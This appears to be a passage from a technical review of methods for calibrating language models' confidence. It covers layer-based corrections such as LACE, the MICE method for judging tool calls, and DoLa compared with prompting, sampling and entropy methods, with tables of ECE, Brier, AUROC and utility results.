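Zhou and colleagues found that some earlier layers were better calibrated than the last one in languages other than English, and they built three corrections from those layers. All three still take the model's answer from the last layer. The simplest takes its confidence from the single best layer, with the mixed results already described. The second averages the probabilities from every layer whose average ECE across languages is lower than the last layer's. The third, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), chooses these layers separately for each language and can also add a temperature for each language.

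The table shows results on MMMLU, averaged over languages.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Aya: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.683 |
| Last layer, one temperature | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.683 |
| Average of good layers | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.238 | 0.686 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.684 |
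| LACE, temperature per language | 0.043 | 0.197 | 0.734 | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.685 |

The two models seem to have different faults. Aya was overconfident in every language. A single temperature lowered its Brier score as much as averaging the layers did, and neither changed AUROC by more than 0.003. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a non-decreasing curve to the last layer's confidence, reached a Brier score of 0.220, better than LACE without its temperatures. Aya's earlier layers therefore added little beyond what correcting the final probability could achieve.

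In LLaMA3, using a single temperature barely helped, while averaging the layers raised AUROC by about 0.10. The effect was even larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where LACE raised AUROC from 0.652 to 0.794 and lowered the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.158. These figures are averages over languages, so the improvement can't come only from assigning lower confidence to difficult languages. The earlier layers evidently helped separate right answers from wrong ones within a language.

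The answer format may explain some of that improvement, because in some languages LLaMA3's last layer assigned part of its probability to tokens other than the four answer letters. Zhou and colleagues report that the advantage of late-intermediate layers also appears with two other ways of scoring the options, so the format is less likely to explain all of the improvement.

LACE's very low ECE is weaker evidence. In the main comparison, LACE could use a different temperature for each language, while the last layer used one for all of them. Without temperatures, LACE had half the ECE of a plain average of layers on LLaMA3, but a slightly worse Brier score. Much of LACE's gain on this test may therefore be a better fit to ECE, which it uses to select layers.

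Results were less consistent for written answers. Outside English, using a single layer chosen on validation data lowered LLaMA3's ECE from 0.384 to 0.251 on the mathematics problems in MGSM, but only from 0.257 to 0.240 on MKQA, a set of open factual questions. In English, it raised the ECE from 0.148 to 0.176 on MGSM and from 0.155 to 0.250 on MKQA.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier that uses the confidences at all layers to choose a layer for each answer, without the language as an input. Choosing a layer this way is similar to setting a temperature for each input. On MGSM, the classifier's ECE in languages other than English was 0.192, about the same as LACE's 0.193. The last layer's confidence on MGSM was nearly the same in every language, so a method could reduce the ECE just by lowering confidence more in the languages with lower accuracy. An AUROC would show whether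 the classifier does more than that, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one for this comparison.

### Comparing the text decoded at each layer

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used earlier layers to judge tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. They reasoned that a command that forms gradually over the layers deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly near the end.

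After the model writes its command, the method applies the unembedding matrix at every earlier layer and takes the top token at each position, which gives one rough draft per layer. A second language model measures how similar each draft is to the final command. A classifier trained on 1,500 commands marked right or wrong combines these similarities with the command's final probability.

The table compares this classifier, here a random forest, with a simpler correction that uses only the final probability and replaces it with the accuracy observed at similar probabilities.

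| Model | Calibration error: final probability | Corrected | With layers | Utility: corrected | With layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.312 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

Utility measures how well the confidence guides decisions. A correct command earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and doing nothing earns 0, so acting is worthwhile only when confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The table gives the average utility over all such thresholds.

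The simpler correction had already repaired calibration on this dataset, and the earlier layers did not improve it further. They did help distinguish good commands from bad ones, as the higher utility shows. This fits Huang and colleagues' observation that wrong answers in Mistral-7B had a slight tendency to settle later.

The advantage did not carry over reliably to tools that were absent from the training examples. For those tools, the random forest had a higher utility than the simpler correction in only one of the three models, although the simpler correction could use examples from every tool. So part of what the random forest learned may have been specific to the tools it was trained on.

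### DoLa and the limits of changing the decoding

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses earlier layers to change the answer itself. It contrasts a late readout with an earlier one in order to favour tokens whose scores rise late. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, the new logits are

$$\tilde z = z^{(L)} - \alpha z^{(\ell)}$$

with α = 0.2. Suppose two tokens have final logits of 5 and 4.5, and an earlier layer gave them 4 and 1. The contrast produces 4.2 and 4.3, so the second token takes the lead. A temperature could never do this.

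The contrast has little effect if the same wrong token already leads by a wide margin at the earlier layer. If the margin is 4 at the earlier layer and 5 at the final layer, the contrast lowers the final margin to 4.2, and the confidence falls only from 0.993 to 0.985. Huang and colleagues took their earlier readouts from two and four layers before the last, where large margins are common in confident answers.

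One study compared DoLa with four other methods on 4,422 questions, using the post-trained LLaMA-3-8B. The first method prompted the model to answer "I do not know" if it was unsure, and the second prompted it to review its first answer. The third sampled several answers and abstained if too few agreed, and the fourth rejected answers with high entropy. The final column shows how many of the confident correct answers each method kept.

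| Method | High-confidence errors | Reduction | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | | 100% |
| Prompt that allows "I do not know" | 306 | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Review of the first answer | 308 | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Agreement among samples | 302 | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa | 297 | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Entropy threshold | 308 | 4.8% | 97.0% |

Huang and colleagues required each method to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. Two of the five methods did not, and none of the others removed more than 8.3% of the errors. Even DoLa may have done more harm than good. It removed 27 errors but lost 2.9% of the confident correct answers, which is more than 27 answers if there were more than about 930 to begin with. There probably were, because nearly half of this model's answers in the full set of questions were both confident and correct.

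When asked to review its first answers, LLaMA-3.1 kept only 1.9% of the correct ones. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that language models give too much weight to contradictory advice. If a model abandons nearly all its answers when asked to check them, its changes don't help identify which answers were wrong.

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't undo what post-training did to its weights. The result favours the view that confident errors come from poor ranking or missing knowledge, with the wrong answer already well ahead before the last step. But their more specific explanation for DoLa's failure, that growing margins affect the network by layer 24, is hard to reconcile with their curves for Mistral-7B, where the margins stay near zero until layer 26.

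The test is not decisive, mainly because it counts an error as removed only if the model abstains, hedges or gives the correct answer. A perfect temperature would not make the model do any of these, so it would score 0% even if it made every probability accurate. The failure of the five methods is therefore not evidence against the explanation that the logit scale is too large.

The requirement to keep 97% of correct answers also makes large reductions difficult for any imperfect detector. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 catches about 12% of errors while rejecting 3% of correct answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.81 catches about 26%. The probes that Huang and colleagues trained on the last layers of Mistral-7B reached 0.81, so a probe might do considerably better than the five methods. However, Huang and colleagues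 also report that detectors applied after training failed to isolate confident errors in four model families.

The test also does not show that training is the only remedy, because bounded-margin DPO was evaluated on a different model and compared with standard DPO, not with an unmodified model.

| Correction | What it changes | Result | Explanation it supports or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature, similar questions | Logit scale | Removed 47% to 87% of the ECE in four models | Fits an excessive logit scale, but also a failure to separate easy from hard questions |
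| One temperature, different data | Logit scale | Made two of four models worse | Weakens a constant scale error in the head |
| CALM | Many weights, using a temperature and shift for each token | Lower ECE in four models, with a large loss of accuracy in one | Doesn't locate the fault |
| Average of several layers | Source of the confidence | Higher AUROC in LLaMA3, almost no change in Aya | Supports a loss of information in LLaMA3's last layers; in Aya, fits a scale error better |
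| LACE | Layers, and optionally the temperature, for each language | Lowest ECE in both models | Supports an error that varies with language, but the comparison favours LACE |
| Comparison of drafts from each layer | Adds earlier layers to the final probability | Similar calibration error, higher utility | Supports some unused information about correctness |
| DoLa | Logits, and sometimes the answer | Removed 8.3% of high-confidence errors | Suggests a wrong ranking before the last step; doesn't test the logit scale |
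| Prompts, sampling and entropy threshold | The answer, or whether to give one | Removed 4.8% to 6.8% of these errors | Fits wrong answers that are stable; doesn't test the logit scale |
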